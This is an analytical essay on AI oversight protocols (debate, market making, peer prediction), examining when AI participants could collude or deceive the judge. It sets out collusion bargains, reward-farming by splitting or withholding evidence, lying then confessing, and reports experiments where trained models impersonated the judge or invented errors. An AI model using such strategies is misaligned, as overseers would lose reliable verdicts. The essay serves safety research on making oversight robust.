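Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each AI tries to maximise its chance of winning. Since one debater's win is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

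Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't know about the passport problem or the solution, but each debater had a reason to mention whichever one helped its case. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the best strategy is to tell the truth. They treat this as a claim to test in each setting.

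"AI safety via debate" reports a toy experiment in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. The researchers assigned one program to argue for the correct digit and the other to commit to a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the programs chose them. Because the roles were assigned, the experiment could not show whether debaters would cooperate. In the full proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one.

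### Why the debaters have nothing to share

Suppose the judge gives Alice a reward of r and Bob a reward of 1 − r. The total is 1 whatever they say, so if Alice keeps quiet about a flaw in Bob's answer, she loses exactly what he gains.

Meeting repeatedly doesn't help debaters collude. If two equally skilled debaters, Alice and Bob, agree not to point out flaws in each other's arguments, each earns 0.5 per debate on average. If Alice then exposes a flaw, she earns 1 for that debate. Bob can retaliate by scrutinising everything she says from then on, but if she does the same to him, she still averages 0.5. Breaking the agreement therefore gains her half a point overall, so the agreement fails at every discount factor below 1.

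The argument holds for zero-sum games in general. Each player has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average reward, whatever the other does, and the two guaranteed amounts add up to the whole prize. So a threat cannot push either player below its guaranteed amount, and a bargain cannot raise both players above their guaranteed amounts. Irving and colleagues use this to argue that remembering past debates does not change a debater's optimal play, because it can always do at least as well by treating each debate as a separate game.

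Debate discourages collusion only because the total reward is fixed. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. They summarise the bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It could arise if an overseer rewarded both debaters when both answers seemed good, or penalised both when a debate was inconclusive. Two debaters that met often could avoid the penalty by taking turns to lose, and the judge would then reach clear verdicts that had little to do with the answers.

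### When scrutiny has a cost

If arguing well takes effort, the debaters' combined reward, net of that effort, can vary even when the prize is fixed. In a made-up example, the winner of a debate gets 1, and the two debaters split it if they tie. Checking the opponent's argument carefully takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2, and a debater that checks always beats one that doesn't.

| | B scrutinises | B is slack |
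|---|---|---|
| **A scrutinises** | A earns 0.3, B earns 0.3 | A earns 0.8, B earns 0 |
| **A is slack** | A earns 0, B earns 0.8 | A earns 0.5, B earns 0.5 |

The judge still pays out 1 every time, but the debaters keep 0.6 between them if both scrutinise and the full 1 if both are slack. In a single debate, each does better to scrutinise whatever the other does. If they meet repeatedly and either one's scrutiny ends the slackness for good, the method used for the reviewers gives

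0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.8 + 0.3δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. Patient debaters can therefore sustain slackness even though the judge's payments always add up to the same total.

If the winner gets 1 and scrutiny costs c, the threshold is 1 − 2c. Lowering the cost to 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.9, and removing it raises the threshold to 1, as in the zero-sum case. A larger prize also raises the threshold. If the winner got 10 and scrutiny still cost 0.2, it would be 0.96. But if scrutiny cost more than half the prize, neither debater would do it even in a single debate.

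For an AI in training, a drawback matters in this way only if it reduces the reward, and extra computation doesn't reduce a debater's reward unless the designer penalizes it. A designer may well penalize length, with good reason. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers.

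Their solution was to penalise critiques and rebuttals in proportion to how far they exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Careful scrutiny therefore carries no penalty if it fits within the limit. A penalty on every word would be closer to the example above, because both debaters could then get higher rewards by keeping their debates short and superficial.

If scrutiny takes effort, two debaters that are copies of one model could also both become slack without any bargain. Suppose they make the same choice with probability m, as in the earlier example of two reviewers that share a model. Slackness then earns 0.5m on average and scrutiny earns 0.8 − 0.5m, so slackness has the higher average once m exceeds 0.8. Training that compares average results across many debates could therefore make both copies slacker, although either would have earned more by scrutinising the other.

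Kenton and colleagues' training method samples several critiques of the same solution, so it can directly compare a critique that exposes an error with one that lets the error pass. The critique that exposes the error gets a higher reward as long as the judge recognises the error. This comparison should largely remove the misleading correlation for the critic, because the other debater's solution stays the same.

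### Paying debaters to agree

Some researchers want debaters to cooperate. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study of how a system can learn from debates, making debaters compete can produce worse results than letting them cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes giving both debaters the same objective of reducing uncertainty about the correct answer.

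Rewarding both debaters for progress towards the correct answer would be ideal if the overseer could measure it, but an overseer who needs a debate usually doesn't know the correct answer. The reward would probably depend instead on what the judge believes, and both debaters could then gain by making the judge confident in a wrong answer. They would not need threats to keep cooperating, since their interests would coincide.

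A judge may do little to stop them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models initially disagreed and exactly one was right. In one condition, the models defended their original answers in a debate. In the other, they looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. A weaker model then chose the final answer.

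The weaker model was right 62.1% of the time after the cooperative discussions and 49.2% after the debates. Choosing at random between the two original answers would have given 50%, so the debates did not help it tell which model was right. Most of the advantage of cooperation came from one of the two pairs of models, for which accuracy was 67.6% after cooperation and 46.3% after debate. For the other pair, accuracy was 56.5% after cooperation and 52.2% after debate, and showing the judge two independent arguments did better than either, at 59.3%.

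The models agreed in at least 96% of the cooperative discussions. When they did, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Agreement on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", therefore almost always misled this judge.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They asked the models to seek agreement but did not train them with a reward for it. With such a reward, two AIs could get more of it by quickly agreeing on any answer, and a judge like theirs would rarely catch them.

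### Goals that extend beyond one debate

Standard training treats each debate as a separate episode. Suppose Alice lets one of Bob's errors pass in the first debate, hoping he will return the favour in the second.

1. Alice loses the first debate. The training algorithm makes the statements she made there less likely in future.
2. Bob lets one of her errors pass in the second debate, and she wins. The algorithm credits her win to what she said in that debate.
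3. Nothing connects the second reward to her earlier silence, so training does not reinforce the bargain.

A designer could link debates by adding up the debaters' rewards over a series. If the total reward were fixed, the debaters would still have nothing to gain jointly unless scrutiny took effort.

Even if debate training never rewards bargains across debates, a model may already have goals that favor collusion when that training begins. Two copies of a model might, because of their earlier training, both want the overseer to approve software with a hidden weakness. The judge's rewards would still add up to 1, but if both debaters valued the approval enough, they would prefer a debate in which neither mentions the weakness. The zero-sum argument would no longer apply, because it assumes that the debaters care only about winning.

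Debate training would put some pressure on such a pair, because a copy that exposed the weakness would tend to win, and training would then make exposure more likely. But this works only if a copy sometimes exposes the weakness during training. Tran and Yu's pricing models kept their prices high through further training because they never tried lower ones. The pressure also disappears once training stops. Whether models favour one another without being rewarded for it is a separate empirical question.

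### What the debate experiments have tested

Most experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge find the truth when the debaters actually oppose each other. Early results were mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which training debaters against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

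The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is one of the most informative recent ones because it trained debaters on nearly constant-sum rewards. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. A weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The only other adjustments were penalties for exceeding the word limit or formatting answers incorrectly.

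The researchers compared this with training Alice alone to satisfy the same judge. On held-out problems, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him. Training her against the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The larger benefit was that her accuracy stayed high as training continued. Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it, and her accuracy fell.

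Bob's behaviour is the best evidence on whether the debaters cooperate. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only significant flaws, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and the reward overrode the instructions. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and he had learned the same hostile, nitpicking style as a Bob told to attack.

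In another test, the researchers told both players to mislead the judge, which effectively gave them a shared aim. They told Alice to give a wrong answer, and Bob to defend her answer if it was wrong and attack it if it was right. They also weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words.

At first, Alice and Bob seemed to be colluding. Alice gave wrong answers, and Bob often missed obvious errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was correct. Training ended this, because Alice won more often by solving the problems and Bob won only if she lost. Her peak accuracy was roughly the same as with ordinary debate training. But Bob had learned to invent errors in her work, and the weakened judge often believed him.

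This is encouraging because rewards for winning overcame an instruction to cooperate against the judge. But an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model has learned, and Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misalignment to future work. The players also had no joint reward to lose by competing, so the experiment does not test whether debaters would still compete if going easy on each other earned them more reward.

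Other studies design debates to rule out cooperation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology. Each had to defend an assigned claim and keep to a consistent line of argument. The researchers added the second rule because models trained to be truthful "might otherwise converge toward a shared position". The rule was meant to prevent honest agreement, but it would also make it harder for debaters to collude by agreeing.

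Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. It did not improve when they questioned a single AI that argued for one side. Among AI judges with no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The debaters were not trained on debate, so they had no reward that could teach them to compete or collude.

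*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also assigns sides to its debaters. They read a detective story, and each must argue that a different suspect is guilty. Such designs are useful for studying judges, but they provide little evidence about debaters that choose what to argue.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) state this limitation explicitly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured how well models of different abilities did as debaters and as judges, and used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed as the ability gap between the overseer and the system being overseen grew. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which would give a chess player an expected score of about 91%, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and at most 13.5% for the other three oversight games they studied.

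They assume that both debaters "will faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". They acknowledge that advanced AIs might collaborate to deceive the judge, but treat this as out of scope. The 51.7% is therefore an estimate for debaters that compete. None of these experiments rewarded two debaters more for scrutinizing each other less, so the scrutiny-cost example remains untested.

### Guarantees for an honest debater

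In a theoretical paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras study debates in which the two debaters' expected rewards add up to 1. They show that the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that wins with at least a certain probability, whatever the other debater does. The strategy needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the opponent uses exponentially more.

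The guarantee holds against a malicious opponent only if the other debater uses the honest strategy. Two debaters acting together could both use a different one. The fixed-sum reward is therefore essential, because it gives the debater with the correct answer a reason to use the honest strategy, which wins.

The same researchers extended this work in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which addresses a problem with debates in which one AI, A, splits a question into smaller claims and the other, B, picks one to dispute. A can construct an argument with a single false claim that neither of them could find with any realistic amount of computation. B then has to guess which claim to attack, so A will probably win with a bad argument.

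In prover-estimator debate, A is the prover and still splits up the question. B is the estimator, which gives the probability that each claim is true instead of searching for the false one. As a rough example, suppose A makes 100 claims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. B can rate each claim as 99% likely to be true. Those ratings imply one false claim on average, so B has given a reason to doubt an argument that needs all 100 claims, without having to find the error.

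This guarantee protects B from an opponent that hides its errors, but it would not stop A and B from working together. B could rate every claim as certain, and A would have no reason to object.

The protocol also gives rewards in every round of the debate, so it would be necessary to check that they add up to the same total however the rounds go. If some sets of ratings, or longer debates, gave the prover and the estimator a larger combined reward, the two could again both gain by colluding.

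## Market making: an AI that predicts the judge and an AI that tries to prove it wrong

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out market making in a 2020 post, *AI safety via market making*. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes it as a variant of debate. When debaters' rewards add up to a fixed total, they gain nothing jointly by going easy on each other. In market making the total can vary, so two AIs that look ahead would have a stronger motive to collude.

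### How the training works

This section calls the two AIs the predictor and the arguer (M and Adv in the post). A training session on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program has a security flaw, runs as follows.

1. The predictor states pₜ, the probability it expects the human to give to "yes" at the end of the session.
2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, writes an argument meant to change that prediction as much as possible.
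3. The predictor reads the argument along with the question and makes a new prediction, pₜ₊₁.
4. The two repeat this until the prediction stops changing or they run out of rounds.
5. The human reads all the arguments and states a final probability, p*.

Each AI then gets a loss for each round, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

predictor's loss = −p* log(pₜ) − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

arguer's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

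The predictor's loss is lowest when its prediction equals the human's final belief, p*. If p* is 0.7, the loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 (using natural logarithms). The arguer's loss is the negative of the size of the change in the prediction, so moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.7 gives the arguer a reward of 0.2. The last round has no later prediction, so the change is measured against either p* or an extra run of the predictor.

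For open-ended questions, the predictor assigns a probability to every answer the human might write. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the human's actual answer. The arguer's loss is −KL(M(Qₜ₊₁) ‖ M(Qₜ)), where M(Qₜ) is the prediction in round t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how poorly the old prediction approximates the new one.

After training, the designer discards the arguer and keeps the predictor, which should immediately state what the human would believe after hearing every relevant argument. Hubinger's reasoning comes from prediction markets. Suppose a bet that pays $1 for "yes" costs $0.50, and a trader has an argument that will raise the chance of "yes" to 70%. The trader can buy 20 bets for $10 that are worth $14 on average. If nobody can profit this way, the price should already reflect all the arguments.

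Repeating the rounds matters because a single payment can reward half-truths. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) describe an event with a 10% chance. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, and a second brings it back down to 20%. A seller whose pay depends on how far the buyer's forecast moves does best by revealing only the first fact. In market making, the arguer earns 0.3 for the first fact and can earn another 0.2 in the next round for the second. Once the predictor learns that the second fact always follows, it can forecast 20% from the start. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts, though they call their own oversight mechanism imperfect.

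### Why neither AI may look ahead

Hubinger requires both AIs to be myopic from one round to the next. He compares his scheme to Katja Grace's older idea of paying a possible liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano had concluded that this would fail because a liar who planned ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments.

An example adapted from AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's comment on the post shows how much the arguer can earn by splitting. Suppose 100 hidden coins have been flipped, the predictor estimates how many show heads, and the arguer earns the change in that estimate. The predictor knows only the coins revealed so far and counts each hidden coin as half a head, so it starts at 50.

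Revealing all the coins at once moves the prediction by about 4 on average, the distance between 50 and the true number of heads. Revealing them one at a time moves it by 0.5 each time, up for heads and down for tails, and these movements total 50. The human learns the same thing either way, but the AI earns more than twelve times as much by revealing the coins one at a time.

A myopic arguer has no reason to spread its evidence over several rounds, but it may still be selective. Hubinger expects it to reveal at once everything that pushes the prediction in its chosen direction. If 50 of the coins show heads and the arguer reveals only those, the prediction rises to 75, provided the predictor takes them for a random selection. In the next round, the arguer can earn another 25 by revealing the tails. Later rounds therefore have to correct one-sided evidence.

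The predictor must be myopic too, because the arguer reacts to its predictions. A predictor that looked ahead could try to steer the arguments, and through them the human, towards certainty, because a certain belief is the easiest to predict. A correct prediction has an expected log loss of 0.61 if the human's final belief is 0.7, but only 0.20 if it is 0.95. Hubinger notes more generally that prediction is not always myopic, since a prediction can influence whether it comes true.

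Debate requires only that debaters do not look beyond the current debate. Hubinger thinks market making's stricter condition may be easier to check, because an inspector only has to detect whether an AI plans over several rounds, not how far ahead it plans. He suggests that the human, with the predictor's help, estimate the probability that each AI is looking ahead and add that probability to the AI's loss. But if the two AIs were already colluding, the human would be asking one of them to report on the other.

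### What the pair could gain together

The two loss formulas allow a joint gain. The table compares an honest prediction with two wrong ones, assuming the human will end up believing 0.7.

| Predictions | Predictor's extra loss | Arguer's reward | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, then 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 in turn (average per round) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

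*The author's calculation from the post's loss formulas, with natural logarithms.*

If the AIs were myopic, neither would choose these errors on its own. The predictor does best in every round by saying 0.7, and the arguer cannot gain from a prediction that is already right and doesn't change. But if the two cared about their combined reward, the predictor would start with a wrong prediction and let the arguer correct it, or keep moving its prediction back and forth.

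Adding the two rewards assumes that a point for one AI is worth as much as a point for the other. A designer could make the arguer's reward smaller, which would shrink the problem but not remove it. For small errors, the predictor's extra loss grows with the square of the error, while the arguer's reward grows in proportion to the error, so some error always increases the combined reward. If the arguer's reward were cut to a tenth, the starting error that maximizes the combined reward in this example would be about 0.02.

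Debate's solution of fixing the total reward doesn't work here either. If the predictor lost whatever reward the arguer gained, it could do best by never changing its prediction.

Separate AIs would also need a bargain that benefits both, since the predictor is penalized for its errors. The arguer could offset that penalty by making the human easier to predict. Suppose one-sided arguments can push the human's final belief from 0.7 to 0.95, and each session has two rounds. If the predictor predicts 0.5 and then 0.95, its total loss is 0.89, compared with 1.22 for two correct predictions of 0.7. The arguer's reward is 0.45 instead of zero, so both AIs are better off while the human ends up too confident.

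The predictor could gain by saying 0.95 in both rounds, which would cut its loss to 0.40 and leave the arguer with no reward. The arguer could respond by presenting balanced arguments in all later sessions. By the same calculation as for the two reviewers, that threat sustains the bargain if δ, here the weight on the next session, is at least about 0.60. No experiment has tested this, but the example shows that market making meets most of the conditions for collusion, since the AIs can gain jointly, meet again and see what the other did. Preventing collusion therefore depends largely on keeping them myopic, as Tran and Yu managed with GPT-5.2 in one pricing session.

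A developer could also create the joint motive by accident. If one network plays both roles and training adjusts all of it to reduce the sum of the two losses, early errors by the predictor could lower that sum, so the motive would not depend on a threat. Training the predictor only on its own loss would avoid this.

An overseer can look for such errors in the training records. An honest predictor accounts for how it expects the arguments to change its prediction, so its predictions should be neither too high nor too low on average over many questions. If a prediction starts at p, the squares of its later movements should also add up to no more than p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.24 for a start at 0.6. A predictor that swings between 0.6 and 0.8 adds 0.04 with each move and exceeds the limit on the seventh. Like the index Δ, this test detects a suspicious outcome but not its cause, and a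 badly trained predictor would also fail it.

### Does the prediction settle on the truth?

Shah used his coin example to make a different objection, which applies even if the AIs don't collude. Both AIs can see all the coins, but the human can look at only one at a time. If the predictor states the true number from the start and never changes its prediction, the arguer earns nothing. The arguer can earn more by sometimes revealing a random coin and sometimes revealing nothing. The predictor then can't know what the human will have seen, so its prediction has to keep changing.

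Limiting the number of arguments makes this worse. Suppose 60 of the 100 coins show heads, but the human sees only ten random ones and counts each of the rest as half a head. The human's final answer will be 51 on average, so the best prediction is 51, even though the predictor can see that the true number is 60. Revealing the first coin still moves the prediction by about 0.44 on average.

Hubinger replied that the arguer should take the predictor as given and choose the best argument for the current round. He did not count an arguer as myopic if it considered how its own habits shape what the predictor learns. He conceded that ordinary training would not guarantee this kind of myopia and that it was unclear whether his proposed checks would work. Shah expected the training to miss the truth even with unlimited data. He thought debate was safer in this respect, because self-play in a zero-sum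 game provably converges to an equilibrium.

The two also disagreed about claims the human cannot verify. In debate, the judge only has to pick the better of two arguments, but in market making the human must reach the right conclusion from the arguments. Shah gave the example of adding up a long list of numbers when each argument can mention only two of them. For 100 numbers, each step of a debate can halve the disputed part of the list, so the debate can finish in about seven steps, whereas market making needs about 99 additions.

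Hubinger's answer was to let the arguer cite the predictor. The arguer could tell the human the predictor's sums for the two halves of the list, and the human would only have to add them. This works if the predictor is right about shorter lists, and the human can check the shortest ones directly.

Shah objected that most questions don't break down into smaller ones so neatly. The arguer might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and then justify that answer by citing 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger agreed that the human must insist on smaller and smaller claims. He thought this was possible in theory and wanted to see experiments. Letting the arguer cite the predictor's answers also gives two colluding AIs another way to vouch for each other.

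Even a stable prediction may be wrong, since the human may find a false argument more convincing than any true one. Hubinger accepts that market making shares this problem with debate. To reduce it, he proposes letting each new version of the arguer question the version that wrote the previous argument, with a reward for exposing a lie. If the predictor learns that lies are always exposed, it will ignore them and they will earn nothing. But while the predictor still reacts to lies, an arguer that values later rewards can gain by lying and then confessing. A lie that raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.3, and a confession that lowers it back to 0.5 earns another 0.3.

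### Trials with language models

Experiments so far have not trained the two AIs to respond to the rewards. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that openly available language models could play both roles, but had not yet implemented the reinforcement learning.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried the scheme on a larger scale. They used 16 models from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss), Alibaba (Qwen3) and Meta (Llama 3). The same model played both roles. The models answered five sets of yes-or-no test questions about common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and moral judgments.

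The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The arguer then wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible "without making up information". A session ended after ten predictions or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the final answer with the predictor's first answer.

| Model family | Average change in accuracy, lowest to highest across the five test sets |
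|---|---|
| GPT | −1.0 to +2.7 points |
| Qwen3 | +6.1 to +10.0 points |
| Llama 3 | −0.9 to +5.0 points |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test set. Medium-sized Qwen3 models gained the most, and the version with 8 billion parameters improved by 11 to 18 points. The larger gpt-oss model got slightly worse on four of the five sets. The comparison was with the model's first answer, so some of the gains may have come from giving it another chance to think. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but give no breakdown by model or task.

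The experiment could not show whether the pair would learn to collude. Neither AI received rewards or training for its role, and no human gave a final verdict, so the predictor was answering the question directly instead of predicting someone else's belief. Gho and colleagues assume that both AIs act in good faith and leave deceptive AIs to future work.

Their stopping rule would also need to be stricter. It would treat predictions of 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.6 as settled, even though the arguer would have earned a reward of 0.4. It would also treat predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and then 0.7 as settled, even though they were still rising.

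### Designing the market as well as the traders

Chen and colleagues focus mainly on the rewards that Gho and colleagues left out. They argue that researchers should design markets for AI traders as well as the traders themselves. They propose "HyperMarkets", in which AIs may also supply the money to trade against, gather evidence, help settle questions or adjust the trading rules. The designer chooses all of these together to serve a stated goal, such as accurate prices, while ensuring that human traders do no worse than they would in the existing market.

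The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before running the simulation, in which up to 60 contracts depended on whether a dataset would be released within 12 days. Ten traders had strong AI agents, ten had weak ones, and ten slow traders had none. The researchers scored each market by how much its prices improved on the initial forecasts, minus a penalty for contracts settled wrongly.

Designing the parts together raised the average score from 2.62 to 4.69 on 40 simulated markets held back for testing. Most of the gain came from the trading rule. Executing trades in batches, so that fast agents could not always act first, raised the score from 2.53 to 4.69.

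The number of wrongly settled contracts also depended on how the market paid for evidence. When an AI monitor was paid for each report, it filled the record with repeats of old news, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per market. Paying only for new, independent evidence avoided this. The researchers note that the result follows largely from how they built the simulation, but it illustrates the same weakness as the coins, which is that an overseer who pays for each piece of evidence gets more pieces, whether or not they contain anything new.

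Six further markets used forecasts from two of Anthropic's Claude models. Batches again raised the score but no longer helped the slow traders. The models could not have colluded in these tests, because the researchers asked for their forecasts once and reused them under every set of rules, so the forecasts could not change in response to the rules or to what the other traders did.

Chen and colleagues also want to keep trading separate from deciding outcomes, and would not list contracts that give traders an incentive to cause the event they are betting on. Market making does the reverse, because the outcome is the human's final belief and the arguer is rewarded for changing what the predictor expects that belief to be.

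In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) suggest settling such questions on evidence that anyone can inspect. Traders submit bets and evidence. Once enough evidence has arrived, the market picks an answer at random, with better-supported answers more likely to be picked. The researchers prove that each trader does almost as well as possible by submitting all its evidence and its true belief, whatever the other traders do.

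That guarantee covers a trader acting alone. Suppose a market with two possible answers settles after 100 pieces of evidence, with the formula's temperature set to 1, a moderate value. By calculation, a trader that withholds one piece can shift the probability of an answer by at most about half a percentage point. If traders together withhold 50 pieces and let opposing evidence replace those pieces, they could shift it by about 24 points.

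## Peer prediction: reviewers scored by how well they predict one another

Unlike debate and market making, peer prediction doesn't depend on a human verdict. It scores an AI's answer by how much that answer helps predict other AIs' answers, so an overseer can use it even when nobody knows the right answer. Economists developed the idea to reward honest work in settings such as crowdsourcing, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to evaluate and train language models.

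Two AIs that examine the same question carefully tend to give related answers, and peer prediction relies on this. But their answers can also be related for reasons that have nothing to do with the question, and AIs that exploit this can earn more than honest ones.

### Source, target and expert

In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. The source then earns

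log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's actual answer look more likely to the expert, and negative if it made that answer look less likely.

Every participant takes both roles. Participants earn nothing in rounds when they are the target, but they don't know which role they have, so they have a reason to answer well every time. The expert can be far less capable than the participants. It can also earn a score for accurate probabilities, although this wasn't necessary in the experiments.

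Suppose two AI reviewers, A and B, each say whether a program has a flaw, and half of the programs do. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An expert that knows this gives B's answer a probability of 50% before reading A's. Afterwards, it gives 68% to the answer that matches A's and 32% to the other. With base-2 logarithms, A earns

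log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.444 if they agree, and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.644 if they do not.

The average is 0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644, or about 0.10. This is the mutual information between the two answers, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

*The example of these two reviewers, here and below, is the author's and does not come from an experiment.*

A source can also help by knowing where others go wrong. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius, and then what a random person in the room would answer. The correct answer is four, though three is tempting. Someone who knows the correct answer can often guess the common mistake too, but someone who makes the mistake is unlikely to predict the correct answer.

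### Why honest answers form an equilibrium

If the expert's probabilities are accurate, a source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's. The argument for honesty then has four steps.

1. An AI that lies replaces its honest answer with something it computes from that answer, such as the opposite.
2. The replacement cannot contain more information about the target's answer than the honest answer did. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.
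3. If everyone else is honest, a participant therefore cannot raise its average score by lying.
4. If the others lie too, their answers can only become less informative, so no other equilibrium pays more than honesty.

In the example, if only A reverses its answers, it agrees with B 32% of the time. The expert still expects honest answers, so A's average score falls from 0.10 to −0.30. But the last step allows ties. If both reviewers reverse every answer, they again agree 68% of the time and each earns 0.10, the same as if they were honest.

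The theorem assumes that the participants and experts share the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. Under the second theorem, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, they all come from the same population, and their beliefs don't differ too much.

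For a yes-or-no question with modest differences in belief, about 1,300 participants and as many experts are enough, by the paper's formula, to ensure with 95% probability that the average gain from lying stays below 0.05.\* Smaller groups might also work, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But the experiments used at most a handful of each, so their results are better evidence for the method than for the theorem.

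*\*The author's calculation, with I₀ + L₀ = 1 in the paper's notation. These terms limit how closely answers can be related and how much beliefs can differ.*

### Small experts and large participants

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

In the training experiment, the researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as the model being trained. It also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly.

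The researchers also compared honest and deceptive copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, using experts with 0.135 to 7 billion parameters. Peer prediction told the copies apart better when the expert was smaller relative to the participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large. A model that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. They found a similar trend with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

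Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so it has little use for the source's answer. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so its predictions get much better if the source is honest and much worse if it is deceptive. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources.

However, the detailed results don't show a steady trend. The table gives the share of questions on which an honest copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than a deceptive copy.

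| Expert | Parameters | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 0.36 billion | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 44.3% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 74.1% |

The smallest experts did well, but the expert with 3 billion parameters did worse than chance, and both larger experts did better than the 3-billion one. When the participants had only 1.5 billion parameters, the best expert was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 80.6%.

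Scores also have to identify correct answers, not just honest participants. Across four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with the 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. The correlation between average score and average accuracy varied by subject: it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

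Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers. The results above support this, since a poor choice can lead to rewarding the wrong participant.

### A cue that pays more than the truth

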